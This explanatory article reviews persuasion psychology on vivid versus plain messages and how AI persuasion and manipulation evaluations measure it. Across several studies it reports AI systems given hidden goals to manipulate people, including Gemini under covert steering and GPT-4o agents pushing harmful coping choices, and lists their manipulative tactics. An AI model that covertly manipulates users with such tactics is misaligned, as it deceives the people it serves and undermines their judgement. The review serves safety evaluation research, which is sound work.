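# Emotional vividness in evaluations of AI persuasion

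## What is emotional vividness, and how does it differ from argument?

In the psychology of persuasion, a message's vividness is how concrete it is, how easily readers can picture what it describes, how much it engages their emotions and how close it seems to them. Psychologists have studied vividness for more than forty years, mostly by testing whether a vivid message changes minds more than a plain one that makes the same point. They distinguish it from argument content, which is the claims, reasons and evidence in a message, however they are presented. The distinction now matters for AI systems because researchers have begun to test how well these systems change people's opinions, and a chatbot can present the same facts as a dry summary or a moving scene within seconds.

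A flood warning shows the difference. Suppose a council wants the people on one street (an imaginary one, with imaginary figures) to move their papers upstairs. It could send them this:

> Each year, a home on your street has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding. A flood can begin at night. Within an hour the water can rise above the electrical sockets and cut the power, and it can ruin papers on the ground floor. Keep important documents upstairs.

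Or it could send this:

> You wake at three in the morning to the sound of water moving in the kitchen. The stair carpet is cold and soft under your feet. Within the hour the water is over the sockets, the lights have gone out, and the folder with your passport in it is floating past the fridge. Each year, a home on your street has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding. Keep important documents upstairs.

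The two messages make nearly the same claims. The cold carpet and the fridge add no reason to move the passport. An experiment that compares two such messages is a claim-matched comparison, and if the match is good, any difference in effect comes from the vividness. But a good match is hard to write. The scene suggests that nobody warned the household, which the plain version leaves open, and some readers will take this as another fact about floods.

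Many experiments have compared less closely matched messages. In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, Blondé and Girandola (2016) list ways researchers have made messages vivid, including adding pictures, choosing concrete words over abstract ones, and telling a story instead of giving statistics. Replacing statistics with a story also changes the evidence, because an anecdote describes one instance of an event while a statistic summarizes many (Freling et al., 2014). If a council replaced "1 in 100" with the story of one unlucky family, readers would lose the number they need to judge how worried to be. If they then reacted differently, nobody could tell whether the vivid story or the missing number was the cause.

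### What makes a message vivid

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave the usual definition of vividness in 1980. They called information vivid to the extent that it holds attention and excites the imagination by being "emotionally interesting", "concrete and imagery-provoking", and close to the reader "in a sensory, temporal, or spatial way".

Emotional interest depends on what the reader cares about, so people worry more about a floating passport than a floating gas bill. Concreteness means naming particular things instead of categories, so "important documents" in the plain version becomes "the folder with your passport in it". Concrete detail often provokes imagery, as the sound of water in the kitchen does, but an insurance excess of £340 is specific and gives the reader nothing to picture. Closeness can be in time (tonight rather than 2070), place (your street rather than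 another continent), or the senses (experiencing an event first-hand rather than through someone else's report). Vividness is a matter of degree. The plain flood warning already has some closeness because it mentions "your street", so it is plain only in comparison with the vivid version.

Emotion is only one part of the definition, though it is easily mistaken for the whole. An assessor might write that the tide mark in the same kitchen is 94 centimetres above the floor and that silt fills the two lower drawers. Most people can picture that, but few will feel much. A campaigner might write that the council's neglect is an unforgivable betrayal of every family in the town, which expresses strong feeling but gives readers nothing to picture.

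Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, used a similar difference in an experiment with 45 students, who read warnings about smoking, drinking and weight gain. The plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and so makes an accident more likely. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Another used an image unlikely to upset anyone, of the drinker's reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". The students still rated the two vivid messages about equally vivid, at 8.1 and 7.9 on a nine-point scale, against 6.4 for the plain one.

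Researchers also use the word "closeness" in two ways. In Nisbett and Ross's definition, it is a quality that an author gives the text. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for psychological closeness, a reader's sense that an event is near and relevant to their own life. In that study, some people worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives after a cut in science funding, in which they faced a 14-month wait for a specialist. Others read an expert's story about a girl whose cancer a new therapy had cured. The co-writers felt more psychological closeness than those who read the expert's story.

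### What happens in the reader

Mental imagery is the pictures, sounds and other sensations that a person forms while reading or listening. Narrative transportation, or immersion in a story, is a fuller state, which Green and Brock (2000) defined in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* as "an integrative melding of attention, imagery, and feelings". They borrowed the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from the home world, loses touch with parts of it, and returns somewhat changed. In their questionnaire, readers rate 15 statements on a seven-point scale. One is "I could easily picture the events in it taking place", and others concern emotion, suspense and a wandering mind. Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, describe the state a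 little differently, as empathy with the characters plus imagery of the plot.

Transportation needs a story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, follow earlier work in requiring characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that link those events. A list of arguments may have none of these. The flood scene, in which somebody wakes, an hour passes, and the water puts out the lights, barely qualifies as a story. It probably gives most readers an image or two but transports hardly anyone. A bare chronicle of the night's events would be a story, though it would give readers little to picture. A photograph of the ruined kitchen would be vivid without telling a story. So a researcher who measures only transportation can miss the effects of vivid messages that don't tell a story.

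People also differ, lastingly, in how well they can picture things, and this ability is commonly called "vividness" too. Psychologists measure it separately from the vividness of words. *Correlations between imagery and memory across stimuli and across subjects* explains that researchers score a word for imagery by asking a large group how easily it arouses a mental image, then averaging across people. To score a person, they can ask for ratings of many imagined things and average those ratings. The most established questionnaire for scoring people has a 35-item short form that covers seven senses, with items such as the sight of the sun sinking below the horizon and the feel of sand.

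*Beyond the Obvious* (Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, 2000) reports four studies in which people who form vivid mental images were often less swayed by vivid information than other people were. In the first study, Belgian students imagined winning a holiday, which the researchers described briefly, and then decided whether to swap it for a cruise that came with a friend's sensory, first-person account. The researchers think that vivid imagers look past the most obvious information in a decision and dwell on the rest. A strong imagination seemed to increase the influence of vivid information only when people had nothing else to go on.

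### Why vividness is neither argument nor surface cue

The standard model of persuasion in psychology is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration means careful thought about the points that bear on an issue. Someone who hears the US Treasury secretary argue for a tax reform might rework her own taxes under the new rules and list the pros and cons, forming her opinion by the central route. Her neighbour might back the reform because he trusts the speaker. He is on the peripheral route, relying on a surface cue instead of the arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and a person's place on it depends on how much she wants to think about the message and how well she can. Petty and Cacioppo hold that opinions formed by the central route last longer, stand up better to opposing arguments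 and predict behaviour better.

Vividness is hard to classify as either an argument or a surface cue. The floating passport gives no further reason to expect a flood, so it is not an argument. Surface cues should matter most when people think least, but Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which vividness had an effect only when the researchers had told participants to think the information through.

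The model allows for features of a message that change how much thinking people do, and Smith and Shaffer treat vividness as one of them. An image that fits the argument can draw attention to it and bring related knowledge to mind, while one that does not fit takes up working memory needed for the argument. In their experiment, readers of the "bone-crushing" version recalled more of the arguments than readers of the plain message did, but readers of the snail version recalled no more. This account seems right, if incomplete, and it means that vividness does not necessarily hinder reasoning, since a good image can get people to weigh a sound argument that they would have skimmed.

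Stories are even harder to fit into the model. A reader weighing an argument draws on her own opinions and memories. Green and Brock argue that a reader absorbed in a story attends to the story and may not stop to object. They consider this a different kind of processing, not a small amount of the usual kind.

### How a persuasion experiment works

None of this establishes that vivid messages persuade better, and experiments on that question have had mixed results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used the basic design of a persuasion experiment. They asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation. In some conversations, an AI system or a human persuader argued for the stance. In the control group, a chatbot talked about a neutral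 subject. Afterwards, all participants rated their agreement again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, mood and imagination. The control group shows where opinions end up when nobody tries to change them. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people 8.3 points beyond the control group, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

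The same design works for written text. In the persuasion study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. The control paragraphs covered topics like coral reefs and lighthouses.

Percentage points are hard to compare when studies use different scales, so many researchers report effects in standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. These effects are often written as d. If answers on a 0–100 scale had an SD of 25 points, a d of 0.3 would be a difference of 7.5 points. In the science-funding study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the co-writers scored 0.36 SDs higher on psychological closeness than the readers of the expert's story, and 0.16 SDs higher on support for the funding.

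Experiments on vividness also need a treatment check, a measure showing that readers found the vivid version more vivid, such as the nine-point ratings of the alcohol warnings. Without one, "no difference" may mean only that the message intended to be vivid was dull.

Suppose that two AI systems talk to the people on the flood-prone street. Both make the same claims, but only one makes people picture them. An opinion scale would pick up any extra shift in opinion, but it would not show what caused the shift. If the scene made the flood feel nearer without changing opinion, the scale would show no effect. A count of claims would be the same for both systems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned AI systems one of eight strategies, including storytelling, then measured opinions and counted and fact-checked the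 systems' claims, but it did not measure what participants pictured.

It is less clear whether the difference would matter. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that AI-written letters about climate change stirred people's emotions but didn't make them more likely to act. In a second study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, on cyberattacks against satellites, people who had co-written a story about their own lives ended up 0.54 standard deviations more supportive of protective policy than people who had read a ready-made scenario. That effect is large, but writing a story about oneself differs from reading someone else's in much more than vividness.

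## What do current AI persuasion and manipulation evaluations measure?

Most evaluations of AI persuasion report a single number, such as how far opinions moved or how often a target gave in. When the AI system is free to write vivid messages, that number includes any effect of their vividness but doesn't show it separately.

Researchers use four main kinds of evaluation. They run experiments in which AI systems talk to people, and benchmarks in which the systems talk to a language model playing a person. They also have people or models rate how persuasive a text is, and they count the tactics an AI system uses, whether or not they work.

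### Experiments with people

Experiments with people are expensive, and so far few compare AI systems with human persuaders. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found seven, with a total of 17,422 participants. They concluded that AI systems can match people at persuasion, but that success depends heavily on the set-up. Differences in the model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies. But the seven studies supplied only 12 effects, and a few factors can explain so few results fairly well by chance. The analysis did not include the vividness of the messages as a factor.

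Some experiments record choices as well as opinions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30. Since no sound argument favours the worse fund, the second chatbot must have relied on misleading claims, on people's trust in it, or on how it presented the funds, but researchers can't tell which from the choices alone.

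*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (February 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of information from other influences. OpenAI's o3 model and human persuaders tried to win people over to a proposal, and the researchers compared their success with how they would have done against a "rational bot", a simulated target that responds only to information. When the targets were people acting on their own preferences, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and the human persuaders 45%. The gap between these rates and those expected against the bot was wider than in an earlier experiment, in which the researchers had told people what to value. The researchers infer that the persuaders changed how much people cared about a proposal's features, as well as what they knew about them. Vivid language might do that, but so might a good argument that one feature matters more than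 people had thought. The gap is therefore not a measure of vividness.

### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro can manipulate people. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one study for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

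The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They measured the model's efficacy (how much it changed beliefs and behaviour compared with a control group) and its propensity (how often it used manipulative tactics).

Each participant first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third, the control group, then turned over six flip cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns to Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for police use of facial recognition. Under "explicit steering", Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", it was given the goal but told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

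Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two decisions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3 (or the local equivalent) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to stake a real bonus on their strategy. In health, they compared a stronger food supplement with a gentler one, and could consult an adviser or give up bonus money for a trial pack. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants this at the end.

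They report the results as odds ratios. Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, 174 of the card readers switched sides and 379 did not, so the odds of switching were 0.46. Among those who talked to Gemini under non-explicit steering, 232 switched and 276 did not, so the odds were 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the conversation did no better than the cards. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. "Strengthened" means a person moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale they already leaned towards.

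| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini was most effective in finance, where it also changed what people did with money. About 60% of those who talked to it staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In policy, it changed opinions and led more people to sign a petition, but the rise in donations from 12% to 15% could be chance. In health, it had no clear effect on either action, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

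The health results may hint at an effect of vividness, though the researchers did not set out to test it. The finance cards gave analysts' points about each fund, such as slow growth or high risk, while the health cards were first-person reviews from an invented focus group. One reviewer had taken a sleeping tablet and "felt like I was walking through a thick fog" the next morning. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible readers in health, 47% in policy and only 17% in finance. Gemini did so for 50–59% in health, 55–56% in policy and 42–49% in finance. By this measure, Gemini looks weak in health mainly because the cards did so well there.

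Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views did. Possible reasons include the reviews' vivid wording and their different kind of evidence, the experience of other users. People may also have weaker opinions about a supplement they have never heard of than about facial recognition, and the participants had picked the health problem themselves. A set of cards making the same claims in plain wording would have helped to separate these explanations.

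To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model look for eight manipulative cues in what Gemini wrote to participants in the policy studies. The cues were:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning", which means running down or blaming an out-group
- doubt about the person's environment, such as the news media
- doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
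- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet in the policy studies, the two conditions did not differ significantly in any outcome.

The researchers also tested how cues correlated with outcomes. When Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs and act in line with its goal. When it used othering or cast doubt on the person's environment, they were more likely to change their beliefs. This evidence is too weak to show that emotional appeals backfire. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may look significant by chance. They also did not assign the cues at random, and Gemini may well have appealed to fear or guilt because a person was already resisting.

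Even a firm result about fear would reveal little about vividness. None of the eight cues is imagery or storytelling, and an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. "You will lose everything" would count, though it gives the reader nothing to picture, while the flood scene probably would not, because its 1 in 100 figure is accurate.

The researchers also did not ask participants what they had pictured. They asked whether the chatbot was knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive, helpful and enjoyable, and whether it had engaged with what the participant was saying. The conversations were in text only, and the researchers name mental health, companionship and romance as settings still to study. Participants learned the truth as soon as they had finished, so the studies could not show whether the changes would have lasted.

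### Decisions about feelings

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested decisions about emotional problems. Half of their 233 participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker. The other half considered problems with self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, or criticism at work. For each problem, participants rated one constructive way of coping and three others, which were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. They then talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

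The researchers built three agents from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help, a manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the person towards one of the harmful options, and a third agent had the same goal plus a list of 11 manipulative tactics from the psychological literature. On the emotional problems, people shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3% with the manipulative agent and 41.5% with the agent that had the list. For purchases, the rates in the detailed results were 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%, though the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one. People were also less likely to remark on a hidden motive when the problem was emotional. Fewer than 10% did so with either manipulative agent, compared with 13% (manipulative agent) and 29% (agent with the list) for purchases.

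In this study, "emotional" describes the decision, so a message about an emotional problem can be dry. But one tactic on the list, which Sabour and colleagues call "pleasure induction", comes close to vividness. Their example, which begins "Just think how happy you'll be with this", asks the person to imagine a future feeling but supplies no detail. The agent that had the list used pleasure induction in 45.8% of its responses on emotional problems and 29.8% on purchases, more than any other tactic.

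That agent did no better overall than the one without the list. The tactics may still have worked, because the simpler agent was free to use them too, and the researchers report tactic counts only for the agent with the list. If both agents asked people to imagine being happy, comparing the agents would not show whether this worked. The test was also limited in how emotional it could be, because participants were advising on a ready-made problem from an imaginary user, and the researchers had rightly screened out people with mental health conditions. Someone in the middle of a real quarrel with a friend might respond very differently.

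### Simulated targets

Replacing the human participant with a language model makes tests cheap and avoids manipulating anyone. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) applies nine automated methods to the same 15 AI models, and seven of the methods need a simulated target. In one of these, the AI model talks to a simulated person about eating less meat, and the score is the change in the target's answers to a questionnaire about its intentions. Two others come from OpenAI's tests in 2024. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk the target into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the target to say a codeword without noticing the trick.

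These tests score models on stated intentions, imaginary dollars and games won. If a model in MakeMePay got a donation by telling a moving story about a sick child, its score would include the donation but wouldn't show that the model had used the story.

The methods also disagree about which models persuade best. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the methods' rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two methods rank the models in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation across the eight methods with reliable scores was 0.25, and among the five frontier models it was 0.00. The disagreement over frontier models matters because safety rules mostly concern the most capable models.

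Refusals explain part of the disagreement. In one method, models have to argue for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of defending it, which lowered its score. Among the paragraphs that did support the false claim, its success rate was 91%, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to manipulate people rather than bad at it. A measure of vividness added to these tests will have the same problem, since a model that declines to frighten people may still be able to write a frightening scene.

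The choice of target is a bigger problem for measuring vividness. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that treats its simulated targets as roughly rational, updating their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. A perfectly rational target would react almost identically to the two flood warnings, because the vivid scene adds almost no evidence. The targets are language models, which may well respond to style. But if they behaved like perfectly rational targets, the benchmark would find almost no effect of vividness, however strongly people responded to it.

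Simulated targets can also be too easy to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared two language-model targets with one that used an explicit model of how beliefs depend on each other. Both language-model targets overreacted to trivial persuasion, but the third did not. The ranking of AI persuaders also depended on the target. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) introduces targets with a background of experiences. The most successful method persuaded them 37% of the time, compared with 89–100% on three other benchmarks.

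With differences this large, a simulated target's response to a vivid message is a poor predictor of a person's. Simulated responses could still help researchers choose which messages to test on people.

### Ratings of texts and counts of tactics

Other tests have no target to persuade. In one of the nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, an AI model rewrites a passage by a human author to make it more persuasive. A scoring program trained on people's judgements of pairs of texts then rates the rewrite. In another method, the AI model explains why it favours one debate argument, and a language model compares that explanation with one by GPT-4.

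Vivid wording could easily raise such ratings, but so could an extra argument, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Because longer texts tend to do better with human judges, the researchers removed the effect of length from the rewriting scores and found that the ranking of models barely changed. A similar check for concrete or emotional language would be easy to add. The scores would still measure how persuasive a text seems, which can differ from how much it changes people's views.

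The closest thing to a claim-matched benchmark uses pairs of tweets with similar content but different wording. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues built it in 2024 and recorded how many likes each tweet received. Keeping the content roughly constant helps isolate the effect of wording, but the tweets can still differ in humour, clarity or length as well as vividness. People also like tweets for many reasons besides having changed their minds.

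Counts of tactics measure a model's propensity to manipulate, and they vary even more with the setting. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe a study by Zaman and colleagues (2026) that recorded how often six models manipulated in each of six environments. The model rankings from different environments had an average correlation of only 0.055. DarkBench, one of several benchmarks that Akbulut and colleagues review, looks for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tricks to keep users talking. The tactics these tests count are mostly wrong in themselves, which makes sense for a safety test. Vivid description is often harmless, so it doesn't fit among them. As a result, the tests count even a harmful vivid description only if it also contains a lie or an exaggerated threat.

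### What AI companies and the EU ask for

AI companies partly decide for themselves which risks to test for, and their policies on persuasion differ. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (reported in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) called this threshold "exploratory" in March 2026, and it remains in version 3.1, from April 2026, alongside thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

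Google DeepMind applies the threshold to particular models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among four main areas of risk, and the study by Akbulut and colleagues explains the methods behind the manipulation results Google published for that model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

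OpenAI published MakeMePay and MakeMeSay results in 2024, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and its guidelines for model behaviour. In April 2024, Anthropic published research on how persuasive its models are.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and companies that sign this voluntary code commit to assessing their most capable models for it. The EU's AI Act bans "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both documents define manipulation mainly by its harmful results.

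Google's threshold is also based on results. To find out whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a company needs to know how far the model can change beliefs and behaviour, not whether it does so with vivid scenes or false statistics. Developers are therefore right to measure total effects for this purpose, provided that the test lets the model persuade in every way it could after release.

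### The evaluations side by side

The table below compares three of the automated tests with the human experiments that have the most available detail, including Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' study of eight persuasion strategies. A dash means the researchers neither varied the feature nor measured it separately.

| Evaluation | Argument content | Emotional tactics | Vividness of wording | Imagery or immersion | Modality | Behaviour | Delayed effects |
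|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | – | Counts of appeals to fear and guilt | – | – | Text | Petitions, requests for advice, bonus money | – |
| Sabour and colleagues | Participants' ratings of soundness and informativeness | Counts of pleasure induction, guilt trips and others | – | – | Text | Hypothetical choices | – |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Number and accuracy of claims | – | Storytelling as one strategy, with no rating of vividness | – | Text | – | Opinions after one month |
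| Simulated talks about eating less meat | – | – | – | – | Text | Target's stated intentions | – |
| MakeMePay | – | – | – | – | Text | Simulated donations | – |
| Ratings of rewritten texts | – | – | – | – | Text | – | – |

The imagery and immersion column is empty, and the vividness column is nearly empty, so none of these evaluations can show how much of an AI system's influence came from vivid language. That share could be large or small, but the overall results already include it. For example, if vivid scenes helped Gemini change people's investments, the odds ratios include that effect.

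Safety evaluations do not appear to measure vividness, but researchers elsewhere have begun to study it. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured psychological closeness, and the study of AI-written letters from the future measured emotion.

Every cell in the modality column is filled, but all these tests use text, so their totals leave out anything that a voice, picture or video would add. They also leave out companionship and most effects that take weeks to appear. A better questionnaire at the end of a ten-minute text chat would not measure any of these.

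## Does a vivid or emotional message persuade more than a plain one?

If vividness doesn't affect persuasion, evaluators lose little by ignoring it. Vivid messages do seem to persuade slightly more than plain ones on average, but results vary so widely that the plain message is sometimes more persuasive. After four decades of experiments, psychologists still can't reliably predict when a plain message will work better.

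### An elusive effect

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on whether vivid information persuades more than plain information, and concluded in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Nisbett and Ross had expected vivid information to sway people more because it holds attention and is easy to recall.

They thought the experiments might be partly to blame. Researchers had made messages vivid in many different and imprecise ways, and testing in a laboratory might hide the effect. A vivid poster stands out on a busy street, but a student in a laboratory has only one message and knows she should read it, so a plain message gets her full attention too.

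Perhaps the vivid messages also weren't vivid enough. Smith and Shaffer note that most experiments on vividness didn't check whether participants found the vivid message more vivid, and that some merely compared a video with printed text. Weak treatments could explain why so many researchers found no effect, but not why others found the vivid message less persuasive. If vividness helps a message persuade, adding a little of it should make little difference rather than make the message less persuasive.

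In 1988, Taylor and Thompson, with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood, tested whether the effect was an illusion. Their paper, *The Vividness Effect*, reports two experiments. According to Blondé and Girandola, people judged vivid messages more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. The result for attitudes is shaky, since they list only 33 participants for it and an effect of −0.11 SDs, and the true effect could lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6.

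Judgements of a text's persuasiveness can differ from its effect on attitudes, so tests that rely on ratings can mislead. Raters have to guess how a text would affect a reader. Those who believe, as most people do, that vivid messages work will give a vivid text a higher score even if it changes nobody's mind. Adding more raters won't fix this if they all share the belief. A scoring program trained on such judgements, like the one in the rewriting test that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, could learn the same error. An AI system could then rank higher by adding colourful details that persuade no one. Measuring changes in readers' own opinions avoids this problem.

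### When vivid wording gets in the way

Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested the idea that vividness does make messages more persuasive, but that the effect doesn't show up in laboratories because everyone there is made to pay attention. They played people vivid or plain recordings about airline terrorism and private schooling, telling some listeners to concentrate and leaving others free to attend to whatever they liked. The second group remembered less of the vivid message than of the plain one and agreed with it less, the opposite of what Frey and Eagly had expected. A second experiment gave the same result. Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful language and metaphors had interfered with listeners' grasp of the argument.

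Vivid wording may also weaken a message by evoking an image that works against its argument. Smith and Shaffer's terrorism message argued that airlines should not publicize threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer point out that a listener who pictures one on her own flight would probably want to be warned.

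Smith and Shaffer therefore tested whether the fit between image and argument matters. They gave 288 students a minute to read a message against publicizing threats. Some read a plain version, and some read a version with ill-fitting images, closely modelled on Frey and Eagly's. Others read a version with images that suited the argument. One such image, "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, suggests that many threats aren't worth publicizing.

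Each version came with either strong or weak arguments. One weak argument was that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. A reader who thinks carefully should accept strong arguments and reject weak ones, so a bigger gap in agreement between the two suggests more thought. The table shows how much the students favoured the message's position, on a nine-point scale.

| Arguments | Plain | Fitting images | Ill-fitting images |
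|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5.75 | 6.49 | 5.27 |
| Weak | 3.67 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| Gap | 2.08 | 2.59 | 1.19 |

The gap was significantly larger with fitting images than with ill-fitting ones, but neither gap differed significantly from the plain version's. Among students who don't much enjoy thinking, both gaps differed significantly from the plain version's. However, the test of whether these students responded differently from the rest just missed significance, so the evidence that fit matters is only suggestive.

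The ill-fitting images may also have helped the weak arguments, which scored 4.08 with the images and 3.67 without, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive but helps weak ones, so someone with a weak argument has a reason to use it.

Even these careful experimenters did not make exactly the same claims in their plain and vivid texts. In their earlier experiment on health warnings, the plain text mentioned that smoking depletes the immune system, while one vivid text described a smoker lying in bed, sweating and vomiting "for weeks on end". The vivid text also made a stronger claim about how ill smokers get.

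### The average of 43 experiments

Blondé and Girandola combined the results of 43 experiments, reported in 27 articles and carried out between 1976 and 2015. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to a more vivid or a less vivid message. The more vivid messages had an average advantage of 0.31 SDs on attitudes and 0.39 SDs on intentions to act. The experiments in their table had 5,188 participants in total, most of them American students. Blondé and Girandola report 7,575, but this counts people twice if they answered questions about both attitudes and intentions.

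These averages are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola found 57 eligible articles but dropped 30 because they couldn't get the full text or the figures they needed. They also left out non-significant results reported without means and standard deviations. Many of those effects were probably close to zero, so omitting them would raise the average. The plots of the results were also lopsided, as they would be if small studies with weak effects were missing. Blondé and Girandola considered bias unlikely because a statistical test for missing results fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

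A few extreme results also raised the averages. Without them, the average effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Blondé and Girandola describe the findings as unchanged, which is true of their direction but not of their size. One of the largest effects, 1.82, came from 40 students who studied chemistry with either words or animated graphics, which is very different from receiving a persuasive message. The largest, 2.22, came from comparing statistics with a personal story, which differ in evidence as well as vividness.

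This mixture is the biggest problem with the average. Blondé and Girandola counted 12 ways of making messages vivid, from sound effects to testimonials. Testimonials tended to have larger effects on intentions, and contrasts between abstract and concrete material tended to have smaller ones. The evidence is limited, since only five experiments on intentions used testimonials. But if the pattern holds, the average overstates the effect of vivid wording when the claims stay the same.

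When an experiment had more than two versions, Blondé and Girandola compared only the most vivid with the least vivid. This affected only three experiments, so it can't have changed the average much. It matters more for their finding that the fit between image and argument made no difference, because they coded Smith and Shaffer's experiment as one with fitting images and so left out its direct comparison of good and bad fit.

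Small experiments may explain much of the long dispute. Half had 96 participants or fewer. If the true effect were 0.31, researchers testing 96 people would have only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. They could easily miss the effect and then look for a psychological reason for its absence. But chance doesn't explain all the disagreement. Blondé and Girandola estimate that about three-quarters of the variation in the attitude results came from real differences between the experiments.

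### How vividness might work

The oldest explanation is that vivid details may make examples easier to remember. People partly judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic.

Reyes, Thompson and Bower tested this in *Judgmental Biases Resulting from Differing Availabilities of Arguments* (1980). Mock jurors read evidence about a man accused of drunk driving. In the plain version of one piece of prosecution evidence, he knocked a bowl to the floor at a party. In the vivid version, the bowl held guacamole, which splattered over a white shag carpet. The added details hardly make it more likely that he was drunk. Vividness had no effect on the jurors' judgements at first, but two days later they leaned towards the side whose evidence had been vivid. If this result is typical, a questionnaire given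 right after a conversation could miss much of the effect.

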